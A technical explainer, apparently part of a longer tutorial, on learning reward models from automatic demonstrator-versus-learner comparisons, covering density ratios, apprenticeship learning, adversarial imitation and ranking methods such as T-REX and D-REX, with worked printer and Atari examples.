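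If the assumed options are wrong, the inferred preferences can be wrong too. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

The researchers tested such errors in small grid worlds with simulated people. Many did little damage, and some helped. Results were worst when the robot's set contained the best option but the person's did not, the person's set contained some options that the robot's lacked, and both sets contained the option the person chose. Average regret, meaning the reward lost by acting on the mistaken belief, was 2.06 in these cases, compared with 0.23 when the robot's set contained all of the person's options plus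 the best one. In the extreme case, the person's choice was the worst option in the robot's set, and the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted.

A falsely labeled automatic pair is an example of that extreme case. The assumed set has only two members, so if the rollout is better, the demonstration is the worst option and the update moves the learner in the wrong direction. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set when in doubt, which makes this less likely. They used tiny grid worlds and drew most of the choice sets at random, so their regret figures won't carry over to language models. But the direction of the error follows from the logic of the choice, as does the benefit of a larger set, so comparing each demonstration with many varied rollouts should help.

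### Policies and single attempts

The statement that the demonstrator is better than the learner on average is about two policies. It is a different kind of data from a statement about two trajectories, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make precise. Each piece of feedback, in their framework, rules out some reward functions and leaves a feasible set of candidates. Write $G(\omega; r)$ for the total reward of a trajectory $\omega$ under reward function $r$, and $J^{\pi}(r)$ for the average total that a policy $\pi$ earns. The two kinds of feedback leave these candidates:

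$$\text{trajectory } \omega^2 \text{ preferred to } \omega^1: \quad \{r : G(\omega^1; r) \le G(\omega^2; r)\}$$

$$\text{policy } \pi^2 \text{ preferred to } \pi^1: \quad \{r : J^{\pi^1}(r) \le J^{\pi^2}(r)\}$$

Their example of a policy comparison is a person who watches videos of two people driving and says who drives better. The better driver overall may still have the worst single trip. The definition also requires both policies to be in the same environment, so it doesn't cover comparing one driver in the rain with another in sunshine.

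*A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) trained reward functions on policy comparisons, which Lazzati and Metelli later presented as new. Each comparison required only that the average reward be at least as high under the better policy as under the worse one.

Automatic labeling applies a single comparison between policies to many pairs of trajectories. In the example with means of 70 and 60, the true scores satisfy the policy comparison but contradict 24% of the trajectory comparisons. If each label is a hard constraint, a single wrong one removes the true reward function from the feasible set, and the chance that ten independent pairs are all labeled correctly is only 6%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a wrong label makes the true reward function less likely but doesn't rule it out.

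One remedy is to compare averages. If each side of the pair is the average of ten attempts, the wrong side comes out ahead only about 1% of the time. But each comparison then needs far more data. In Lazzati and Metelli's guarantee for their own algorithm, halving the allowed error requires about four times as many recorded attempts by each policy. Averaging also yields fewer labels, because ten demonstrations and ten rollouts make a hundred automatic pairs but only one comparison of averages.

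More demonstrations would make the demonstrator's average more certain, but would not rank the learner's attempts. Sikchi and colleagues point out that even unlimited expert data cannot rank all trajectories, whereas preferences can. If one rollout nearly succeeds and another fails completely, the automatic labels place both below the demonstration and include no direct comparison between them.

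## What the reward model learns, and why the comparison is repeated

The reward model scores each rollout, even if no pair compares two rollouts directly. It learns these scores only from how often each kind of behavior appears among the winners and among the losers. With enough data, those two frequencies completely determine the scores, regardless of how good the behavior is.

### From labels to a density ratio

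Take a single prompt. Write $p(y)$ for the probability that the demonstrator gives response $y$, and $q(y)$ for the probability that the learner does. The program draws the winner of each pair from $p$ and the loser from $q$. A pair in which $a$ beats $b$ therefore turns up with probability $p(a)\,q(b)$, and a pair in which $b$ beats $a$ with probability $p(b)\,q(a)$. Among the pairs that contain both, the odds that $a$ is the winner are

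$$\frac{p(a)\,q(b)}{p(b)\,q(a)} = \frac{p(a)/q(a)}{p(b)/q(b)}.$$

The Bradley-Terry model puts the same odds at $e^{r(a)-r(b)}$. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted odds equal the real ones, so a sufficiently flexible reward model with unlimited data ends up with

$$r(y) = \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} + c.$$

The fraction, called the density ratio, is how likely the demonstrator is to produce a behavior divided by how likely the learner is to produce it. The constant $c$ is arbitrary and can vary from prompt to prompt, because Bradley-Terry uses only differences in reward. Lambert gives an older form of the model in which each item has a positive "strength" and wins in proportion to it. In automatic comparisons, the strength of a response is its density ratio.

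The formula holds only when $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ are both above zero. If the learner never gives a response that the demonstrator sometimes gives, that response always wins, and training pushes its score up without limit. Long texts rarely repeat, so a reward model can't count how often each one wins. It has to estimate the ratio from features that many texts share, such as length, tone or ending with a moral. In the Atari experiments, the reward model also trained on the annotator's judgments, which moved its scores closer to the game's points. The formula therefore describes only what the automatic pairs contributed.

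### Three answers about a printer

Suppose a customer asks why a printer has stopped working, and there are only three possible answers. The demonstrator is an experienced support worker who likes to restart things. All the numbers are invented.

| Answer | Demonstrator, $p$ | Learner, $q$ | Density ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart it | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| Reinstall the software | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | −0.41 |
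| Check for a paper jam | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.61 |

Out of 1,000 automatic pairs, about 370 compare "restart" with "paper jam", and "restart" wins 350 of them, or 95%. The gap between the two rewards is 2.86, and $\sigma(2.86)$ is also 0.95. Another 250 pairs contain the same answer twice and don't affect the scores.

Now suppose this model of printer nearly always stops because of a paper jam. The third answer is then the best one, and the learner, which gives it half the time, does better than the demonstrator. The reward model still gives the third answer the lowest score, because that answer loses 450 of the 500 pairs that compare it with a different answer. More data won't help, because it would only make the estimate of −1.61 more precise.

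The reward measures which answers the learner should give more or less often to resemble the demonstrator, so even the demonstrator's favorite answer can score lowest. Suppose the learner said "restart" 90% of the time and gave each of the others 5% of the time. The reward for "restart" would be $\log(0.7/0.9)$, or −0.25, the lowest of the three, because the learner says it more often than the demonstrator does.

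Sometimes that is close to quality. Suppose the demonstrator picks answers with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R(y)}$, where $R$ is the true quality and $\beta$ measures reliability. Then

$$\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = \beta R(y) - \log q(y) + \text{constant}.$$

The score is the answer's true quality, scaled, plus a bonus for answers the learner rarely gives. If the learner is equally likely to give any answer, the bonus is the same for each, and the reward model recovers the demonstrator's idea of quality. This helps explain why an Atari agent could learn something useful from pairs with a very poor early clone. But as the learner comes to resemble the demonstrator, the bonus increasingly cancels the quality term.

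### When the learner catches up

The learner now trains on the reward with the KL penalty described earlier, using $\lambda = 1$ and its own starting point as the reference model. The ideal new policy is then proportional to $q(y)\,e^{r(y)}$. Substituting the density ratio $p(y)/q(y)$ for $e^{r(y)}$ gives $p(y)$, so a perfect update would make the learner behave exactly like the demonstrator. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, prove a version of this for language models that use their own probabilities as the reward.

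Real updates move the learner only part of the way. The next table shows the rewards a program would get by collecting new rollouts and fitting a new reward model at three points in training. Halfway, the learner gives the three answers with probabilities 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30.

| Answer | At the start | Halfway | At a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart it | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Reinstall the software | −0.41 | −0.22 | 0 |
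| Check for a paper jam | −1.61 | −1.10 | 0 |

Once the learner matches the demonstrator, "restart" is ranked above "paper jam" exactly as often as below it. Every label still ranks the demonstration first, but the labels cancel out. The best prediction for any pair is therefore 50%, so the reward is the same for every response and provides no signal for changing the learner.

A reward model fitted at the start and never updated would keep scoring "restart" at 1.25. Under those scores, a learner that matches the demonstrator averages 0.63, while one that tells every customer to restart the printer averages 1.25. Further training would therefore push the learner past the demonstrator's behavior and toward always saying "restart". A KL penalty limits how far it goes, but only with the right $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 would give a policy that says "restart" 94% of the time.

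The remedy is to sample fresh rollouts from the current learner, pair them with demonstrations and fit the reward model again.

### Fresh rollouts and exploits

Fresh rollouts also correct the reward model's mistakes about behavior that was missing from the original pairs, such as the exploits that agents found in the frozen Atari reward models. Suppose an agent learns that standing on a ladder earns a high reward, and ladder clips come to make up 30% of its play but only 1% of the demonstrator's. In fresh pairs, these clips lose far more often than they win, so their reward moves toward $\log(0.01/0.30)$, or −3.4. The reward falls further the more the agent uses the exploit, even if nobody has noticed the problem.

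Renewal also lowers the reward for good strategies that the demonstrator never used. The Breakout demonstrator never tunneled behind the wall, so if an agent learned to tunnel, its reward for doing so would collapse at the next renewal. The reward model can't distinguish an exploit from an improvement by frequency alone, because both are things that the learner does and the demonstrator doesn't. Renewal therefore protects against reward gaming by holding the learner to the demonstrator's behavior.

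Some direct evidence suggests that fresh rollouts matter for language models. Chen and colleagues paired 50,000 reference answers with responses from a 7-billion-parameter model and trained the model on the pairs for several passes. Most of the gain came in the first two passes, and training longer on the same rollouts never matched the scores from a second round with new ones. The second round also had twice as much data, because it kept the old rollouts and added 50,000 new ones. This may explain part of the difference, since more pairs did help in a separate test within the first round. But the flattening after two passes is what we would expect from the density ratio, because the old rollouts no longer match what the model produces.

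### Apprenticeship learning

The idea of comparing an expert with a growing collection of the learner's own attempts goes back to *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000). Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behavior, but far too many reward functions do. *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer in The Gradient, gives the simplest case, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so "explains" any behavior.

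Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that separates the observed policy from other policies as widely as possible. For when only recordings of the expert are available, they gave a loop, which The Gradient describes. The loop starts with a random policy and finds the reward on which the expert outscores that policy by the widest margin. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy on that reward. The loop adds this policy to the ones it compares with the expert and searches for a reward again.

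Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a similar loop into a method of imitation with a guarantee. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a driver, the features might be which lane the car is in and how close the next car is. Write $\mu(\pi)$ for the list of feature totals that policy $\pi$ accumulates on average, with later steps counting for less, and $w$ for the weights. The policy's expected reward is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Each round solves

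$$\max_{t,\,w}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot\mu_E \;\ge\; w\cdot\mu(\pi_j) + t \;\text{ for every earlier policy } \pi_j, \qquad \|w\|_2 \le 1,$$

where $\mu_E$ holds the expert's totals. The margin $t$ is the expert's lead over the closest rival. The program trains the best policy it can for the new weights, adds it to the list and repeats, stopping when the margin is no more than a small number $\epsilon$.

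At that point, some mixture of the policies found so far has feature totals within $\epsilon$ of the expert's. (Following a mixture means picking one of the policies at random at the start of each run.) Its expected reward is then also within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, whatever the true weights are, provided the weights are no larger than the method allows. The learner can therefore perform as well as the expert without anyone finding out what the expert wanted. Abbeel and Ng say that their method may not recover the true reward.

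These constraints compare averages over whole policies, so they avoid most of the false labels that come from pairing single attempts. But they still measure similarity to the demonstrator, as a driving experiment illustrates. One of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the program imitated all five. In the "nasty" style, which aimed to hit as many cars as possible, the demonstrator was in a collision about 12% of the time and the learned driver about 13%. The learned weight on collisions was strongly positive for this style and negative for the "nice" one. An imitation method is correct to reward crashing when the demonstrator tries to crash, but that reward would be unsuitable for a real car.

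Finding the weights is equivalent to training a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, with the expert labeled +1 and all the earlier policies labeled −1. Paul Christiano's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, on Arbital, describes a problem this can cause. Suppose a human player sometimes collects a star that the agent can't learn to reach. The classifier may learn the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. An agent trained on that rule chases stars and scores very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means. Christiano suggests having the human look at the rule and stop collecting stars, then retraining the classifier.

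Christiano also says that the method will never outperform the expert. This is true of the final mixture, because its totals must match the expert's, neither exceeding them nor falling short. An individual policy from the loop might do better, since each one is optimal for some guess at the reward, and Abbeel and Ng promise performance "comparable to or better than" the expert's.

The old policies stay on the list because, as Christiano's essay explains, the classifier and the learner can go through repeating cycles if the classifier trains only against the latest policy. In the printer example, a learner with no penalty for drifting would respond to the first reward model by always saying "restart". In the next batch of pairs, "restart" would be the only answer that the learner gives more often than the demonstrator, so it would get the lowest score and the learner would stop giving it.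 The batch after that would favor "restart" again.

However, old rollouts distort a Bradley-Terry reward model. Suppose the learner has matched the demonstrator, but half of the losing answers in the data come from its first version. The losing answers then have the same mix as the halfway learner's, and the reward model gives "restart" a reward of 0.44 when it should give zero. Abbeel and Ng's loop doesn't have this problem, because it stops as soon as no reward can separate the expert from a mixture of the policies on the list.

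### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Apprenticeship learning needs someone to choose the features, and in its original form it solves a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) replaces the list of features with a neural network called the discriminator, and the learner takes only one small step before the discriminator trains again.

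The discriminator $D(s,a)$ looks at a situation $s$ and an action $a$ and outputs a number between 0 and 1. In Ho and Ermon's convention, a high number means that the pair probably came from the learner. (Many later papers reverse this.) The two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

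The averages run over the learner's behavior and the expert's. $H(\pi)$ is the entropy, which measures how random the learner's actions are, and Ho and Ermon set its weight $\lambda$ to zero in all but one of their tasks. Training repeats three steps:

1. The learner acts in the environment, and the program records what it does.
2. The discriminator takes one gradient step toward separating this recording from the expert's.
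3. The learner takes one reinforcement learning step, treating $\log D(s,a)$ as a cost to reduce.

For the third step, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which keeps each new policy close to the last. They chose it mainly because the gradient estimates are noisy, but small steps also limit how much the policy changes in response to the latest discriminator.

To see what the discriminator learns, write $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ for how often the learner gets into situation $s$ and takes action $a$, and $\rho_E(s,a)$ for the same frequency in the expert. The best possible discriminator is

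$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)+\rho_E(s,a)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log\frac{1-D^*(s,a)}{D^*(s,a)} = \log\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

This is the log density ratio again. For the three printer answers, $D^*$ would be 0.22, 0.60 and 0.83, so the learner's reward, $-\log D^*$, would be 1.50, 0.51 and 0.18. The scale differs from that of the Bradley-Terry scores, but the order is the same, with the paper jam last. Because these rewards are always positive, an agent may also gain by prolonging a task that can end early.

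When the discriminator is optimal, the learner minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of frequencies, apart from a constant and the entropy term. This divergence is the sum of the KL divergences of each distribution from the average of the two, and it is zero only when they match. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), which studies imitation among several interacting agents, still describes the method this way.

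The frequencies cover situations as well as actions, which is the main advantage over copying. A cloned agent that makes a small mistake reaches a situation absent from the recordings, where it is likely to make a bigger one. Adversarial imitation lets the agent make such mistakes during training and penalizes it for reaching situations the expert doesn't. But Ho and Ermon point out that a finite recording leaves out nearly everything the expert might have done, so a learner that matched it exactly could never do any of those things. A discriminator network avoids this problem to the extent that it treats similar situations alike.

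They tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a three-dimensional humanoid run. The experts were agents trained on each task's true cost, and each demonstration was about 50 steps long. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 1, the new method nearly always reached at least 0.7, even with the fewest demonstrations. On the humanoid it equaled the expert with every amount of data tested, while behavioral cloning never got past 0.6. Two apprenticeship methods with fixed kinds of features, one of them based on Abbeel and Ng's, did worse than random on a four-legged robot called Ant. Behavioral cloning beat the new method only on Reacher, where it needed fewer demonstrations.

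The method needed few demonstrations but a lot of practice, about as much as it took to train the experts on the true cost. Because those experts were very good, behaving like them was nearly the same as doing well. The experiments are strong evidence that the method imitates well, but they don't test cases where the best answer is one the expert rarely gives.

### A score that outlasts the match

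When the learner succeeds, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that it is unsuitable as a reward function. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) accepts a similar limitation and acknowledges that the learned rewards may not correspond to any true reward but can still be used to match the expert. That is fine for someone who only wants the trained agent, but a developer who later wants to train another agent is left with a score that is the same everywhere.

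Fu and colleagues' solution is to build the learner's own probability into the classifier:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a\mid s)}.$$

Here a high $D$ means the action probably came from the expert, and only $f$ is trained. When the learner matches the expert, $D$ must be 0.5, which requires $f(s,a) = \log \pi(a\mid s)$. So $f$ becomes the log-probability of the expert's action and is no longer driven to a constant. Its values for the printer would be −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. The learner still trains on $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which equals $f - \log\pi$, the log density ratio again.

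If the expert is close to optimal, $f$ measures how much better an action is than the expert's usual behavior in that situation. It still ranks the paper jam last, because the demonstrator rarely mentions it.

Even this score depends on the training environment. Learning to turn left at a certain corner is useless if the corridor moves. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into a reward for being in a state and a second term for how promising the state is, and kept only the reward for use elsewhere. Their method did about as well as Ho and Ermon's on ordinary imitation tasks, and far better when the environment changed between training and testing.

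### Scoring one item or two

A discriminator classifies one behavior at a time, while a Bradley-Terry reward model compares two. With equal numbers of demonstrations and rollouts, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p,\;y'\sim q}\big[\log\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big],$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\log\sigma(r(y))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim q}\big[\log\sigma(-r(y'))\big].$$

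Both losses lead to the log density ratio, but the single-item loss also fixes the additive constant. A score of zero then means the behavior is equally likely to come from the demonstrations or the learner, but only if there are equal numbers of samples from each. *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (2020) includes a correction for unequal numbers based on the ratio of the sample counts. With ten rollouts for every demonstration, an uncorrected classifier would score everything 2.3 too low.

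The pairwise loss needs no such correction. When both responses answer the same prompt, any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels out. If hard prompts happened to have more demonstrations than rollouts, a single-item classifier would learn to score every answer to a hard prompt higher, but doing so wouldn't reduce the pairwise loss. However, a pairwise model's scores can't be compared across prompts, and they can all drift up or down together without changing the loss.

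*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the pairwise loss becomes unstable as the learner improves. If the learner's response is identical to the demonstration, the gap is zero and the loss is 0.69 whatever the model's parameters, so the pair has no influence on training. The single-item loss still pulls the score toward zero in this case, because its two terms add up to 1.39 at a score of zero and 2.25 at a score of 2.

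Identical responses are an extreme case, because two writers can have the same habits without ever producing the same story. Most pairs would then contain different texts, each as likely to win as to lose. A reward gap of 2 between two such texts gives an average loss of 1.13, compared with 0.69 for no gap, so the pairwise loss is also lower when the reward is flat. Chen and colleagues prove that a learner that matches the demonstrator is already at the minimum of their pairwise loss. With unlimited data, training therefore settles at the same point under either loss, and any difference in stability has to come from finite samples and imperfect training.

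Some methods instead raise the likelihood of good examples and lower the likelihood of bad ones in two separate terms. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), which learns from patients' treatment records, rejects this because the two goals can trade off unpredictably and need manual balancing. It uses a pairwise Bradley-Terry loss, with experts and stable patients as the winners and patients who went into shock as the losers. The mathematics is the same as for automatic comparisons, but the losers are chosen largely by outcome. If a program sorts all its examples strictly by outcome, $p$ describes the successes and $q$ the failures, and the log density ratio equals the log-odds of success plus a constant, so the reward model does learn which behavior tends to turn out well.

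## Adding ranks below the learner to go beyond the demonstrator

When nobody records how attempts turn out, automatic comparisons sort behavior into only two groups, the demonstrator's and the learner's, so they give little information about which direction is an improvement. Suppose the demonstrations show a robot running at 2 meters per second, and the learner runs at 1.5. The robot in the demonstrations also leans further forward and swings its left leg higher. A reward for speed, leaning, or leg swing would fit every label. Which of these the reward model has learned hardly matters if the aim is only to match the demonstrations, but it matters a lot if the aim is a faster robot, because a robot that leans further and further falls over.

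A longer ranking rules out more reward functions. The ranking could also include attempts at 1 and 0.5 meters per second and one at a standstill, each ranked below the faster ones. If the leg swings equally high at 0.5 and 1.5 meters per second, leg swing can't explain why one attempt ranks above the other, but speed can. A reward that rises steadily from 0 to 2 meters per second may well keep rising at 3, a speed that no attempt in the data reached. The ranking doesn't guarantee this, because many reward functions fit it equally well but differ at speeds outside the data.

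### Starting from ranked demonstrations

Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation) in their 2019 paper on suboptimal demonstrations. It needs a set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A program picks two demonstrations and cuts a clip from each. It then uses the Bradley-Terry loss to train a reward model to give the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration a higher score. A new agent then trains on the finished reward model.

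For each of eight Atari games, the demonstrations were 12 full playthroughs by partly trained agents, ranked by true score. The new agent beat the best demonstration in seven of the games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration, but in Hero it scored 0.

The ranking doesn't have to be perfect. On a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, T-REX coped with about 15% of the pairs being wrong. Crowd workers who ranked the Atari games were right about 63% to 88% of the pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight. In simulated robot tasks, Brown and colleagues also ranked demonstrations by when a training agent had produced them, with later above earlier, and usually got comparable results. (Some language-model methods similarly rank a model's earlier versions below its later ones.)

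Still, someone has to supply the ranking, and the demonstrations have to differ in quality.

### What a ranking adds in theory

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, wanted to produce the ranking without a person. They first show why a ranking is worth having. Write $J(\pi \mid R)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average under reward function $R$, and $R^*$ for the true reward. Their Proposition 1 says that there are tasks with an expert policy $\pi_E$, two worse policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and an inferred reward $\hat R$ such that $\pi_E$ is optimal under both $R^*$ and $\hat R$, but

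$$J(\pi_1 \mid R^*) \ll J(\pi_2 \mid R^*) \qquad \text{while} \qquad J(\pi_1 \mid \hat R) = J(\pi_2 \mid \hat R).$$

Requiring the reward to respect the ranking of expert first, $\pi_2$ next and $\pi_1$ last removes the false tie.

The proof uses a single choice among three actions, and the expert takes the best one. A reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the other two explains the expert's choice perfectly, but the other two get the same reward even if one is a small mistake and the other a disaster. The difference between them matters if the best action later stops working.

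This is a fairly modest result. It shows that such tasks exist, not that they are common, and the expert in it is already optimal, so nobody could do better. A separate theorem covers passing the demonstrator. If the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1, the new policy $\hat\pi$ is guaranteed to beat the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ on average when

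$$J(\pi^* \mid R^*) - J(\mathcal{D} \mid R^*) \;>\; \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the optimal policy $\pi^*$. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the feature totals of $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$, and $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much less each later step counts. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of 0.01 adds 2 to the right side.

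A bad demonstrator makes the condition easier to meet because there is more room for improvement. But the error term includes states that no demonstration visited, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ is small only if the new policy already behaves much like the optimal one. The theorem is therefore mostly a description of what would have to hold for the learner to outperform the demonstrator.

Brown and colleagues also estimate that each random, correct comparison halves the set of candidate reward functions, so seven comparisons would rule out 99% of them. But the comparisons in their own method all rank a less noisy version of one policy above a noisier version. Because these comparisons aren't random, many of them probably rule out the same candidates.

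### Making the ranks with noise

Their method is called D-REX, for disturbance-based reward extrapolation. It has five steps:

1. Clone the demonstrator by copying its actions.
2. Let the clone play many times, replacing a share $\epsilon$ of its actions with random ones, and repeat this for several values of $\epsilon$.
3. Rank each rollout above every rollout that had more noise.
4. Fit a reward model to this ranking, as in T-REX.
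5. Train a new agent on the reward model.

For each Atari game, the clone learned from ten demonstrations and then played 20 times at each of five noise levels, from 2% to 100%. Those 100 rollouts gave 4,000 ranked pairs, and clips cut from them gave 40,000 training examples. For each simulated robot, a single demonstration of 1,000 steps was enough to start the process.

The method assumes that the clone plays better than chance and that adding noise makes it play worse. Consider a simplified model with many possible actions and one best action in each state. If the clone picks the best action a share $\beta$ of the time, and a share $\epsilon$ of its actions are replaced with random ones, it errs with probability $1-\beta(1-\epsilon)$. When $\beta$ is 0.6, the clone errs 40% of the time without noise, 70% of the time when half its actions are random, and nearly always when all of them are.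 Brown and colleagues tested the assumption in all nine of their tasks, and average scores fell almost steadily to the level of random play as noise increased.

The ranking has another advantage over demonstrator-against-learner pairs, because every ranked rollout in the published algorithm comes from the clone. A misplaced black patch like the one in the Atari experiments would appear at every rank, so the reward model couldn't use it to predict the labels.

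The table shows the scores of D-REX, the clone, generative adversarial imitation and an agent whose only reward was one point per time step. Brown and colleagues ran that last agent only on the Atari games. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner.

| Task | Demonstrator, average | Demonstrator, best | Clone | Adversarial imitation | One point per step | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 944 | 2,700 | – | 2,072 |
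| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | −116 | 85 | – | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 5,584 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 35 | 59 | 30 | 0.3 | 69 | 95 |
| Enduro | 86 | 134 | 83 | 62 | 0 | 248 |
| Pong | 4 | 14 | 9 | −3 | −5 | −10 |
| Q\*bert | 770 | 850 | 1,014 | 738 | 17,074 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 530 | 554 | 1 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 427 | 365 | 624 | 1,123 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, all except Pong. That is impressive for a method that never sees a score or a human judgment, but the count somewhat overstates how well it did. The demonstrators were reinforcement learning agents stopped well short of their best, which left plenty of room for improvement. Each D-REX figure is the best of three training runs, chosen by true score, which a user without access to the score couldn't do. In Q\*bert, the agent exploited a known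 loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

The column for one point per step gives even more reason for caution. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, an agent rewarded only for staying in the game also beat the best demonstration, without using any demonstrations. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence for D-REX, because an agent can prolong those games by doing nothing, and the agent rewarded for time scored almost no points in them.

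In the Atari version, agents sometimes sat at the start screen forever, collecting a small reward, so the researchers added recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranked them last. They also never started the clip from the better rollout earlier in the game than the clip from the worse one, which encourages a reward that grows as the game progresses. Both choices are sensible, but they give the reward model information about the direction of improvement that doesn't come from the noise.

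### Fitting the shape of the decline

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, argue that this throws away useful information. Take three rollouts with increasing noise, and hold the total rewards of the cleanest and the noisiest fixed at $r_1$ and $r_3$. The part of the Bradley-Terry loss that depends on the middle total is

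$$-\log\sigma(r_1-r_2)-\log\sigma(r_2-r_3),$$

which is lowest when the two gaps are equal, at $r_2 = (r_1+r_3)/2$. The middle rollout therefore gets the same reward whether its noise level was 50% or 1%.

The theorem is correct, but it assumes that training can set each rollout's total reward freely. A real reward model scores states, and a rollout with 1% noise passes through nearly the same states as a clean one, so their totals have to be close. In the robot tasks, D-REX also discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 30 percentage points, so it never compared noise-free rollouts with ones at 1% noise.

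The measurements are more convincing. Chen and colleagues trained agents on five Atari games and five robot tasks, added noise and recorded the scores. An S-shaped curve fitted the decline almost perfectly, with an average $R^2$ of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit. D-REX's assumption gave 0.812. The curve was

$$\sigma(\eta) = \frac{c}{1+e^{-k(\eta-x_0)}} + y_0,$$

where $\eta$ is the noise level and the other four letters are numbers to fit. Where and how steeply performance fell depended on the task and the agent.

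Their method fits this curve without using the true score. It starts with Fu and colleagues' adversarial method, which learns a reward and a policy from the demonstrations. It then adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy rollouts with the learned reward, and fits the S-curve to those scores. Finally, it trains a new reward model so that each rollout's total reward matches the curve at that rollout's noise level, and trains the final agent on this second model.

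This is somewhat circular, because the heights on the curve come from a reward trained to distinguish the demonstrator from the learner. That reward is unreliable on very noisy play, which was rare in its training data, so Chen and colleagues also added noise to the learner during the adversarial stage.

The new method's learned reward had a correlation with the true reward of 0.94 on HalfCheetah, 0.94 on Hopper and 0.97 on Ant, compared with 0.85, −0.02 and 0.62 for the original D-REX. When D-REX's ranking loss was trained on the new method's rollouts, its correlation on Hopper rose to 0.88, so most of the gain there came from better rollouts rather than the curve. On Ant, the ranking loss reached only 0.20 with the new method's rollouts, so the curve mattered much more.

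The final agents scored between 2.6 and 3.4 times the average demonstration, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 times for D-REX. For both methods, the researchers trained the agent on whichever of five reward models correlated best with the true reward, which again requires knowing the true reward. They also taught a real robot arm a topspin table tennis stroke from five deliberately mediocre demonstrations. The arm succeeded in 75% of attempts, and its successful returns were 32% faster than the demonstrator's.

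However, a high correlation doesn't guarantee a good agent. In *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) replaced the noise with policies that were worse for other reasons, such as having a smaller network or fewer demonstrations to learn from. They objected to noise partly because random behavior isn't the worst possible behavior. A robot that is supposed to run forward mostly stays put when it acts at random. Running backward would be worse, but noise seldom produces examples of it for the reward model to learn from.

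The best variant in HalfCheetah scored more than six times as high as the best demonstration. The variant with fewer demonstrations had a correlation of 0.94 in both HalfCheetah and Ant, but its agents reached only 46% and 61% of the best demonstration's score, respectively.

### Ranks between the learner and the expert

Sikchi and colleagues also generate extra ranks automatically, but put them in a different place. They describe imitation as a game between two players. The policy player tries to earn as much reward as possible, and the reward player tries to find a reward function that agrees with a list of rankings. For each ranking of one behavior above another, the reward player minimizes

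$$L_k(R) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{worse}}\big[R(s,a)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{better}}\big[(R(s,a)-k)^2\big],$$

so it pulls the reward toward 0 wherever the worse behavior goes and toward $k$ wherever the better one goes. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this doesn't keep pushing the two apart once the gap reaches $k$.

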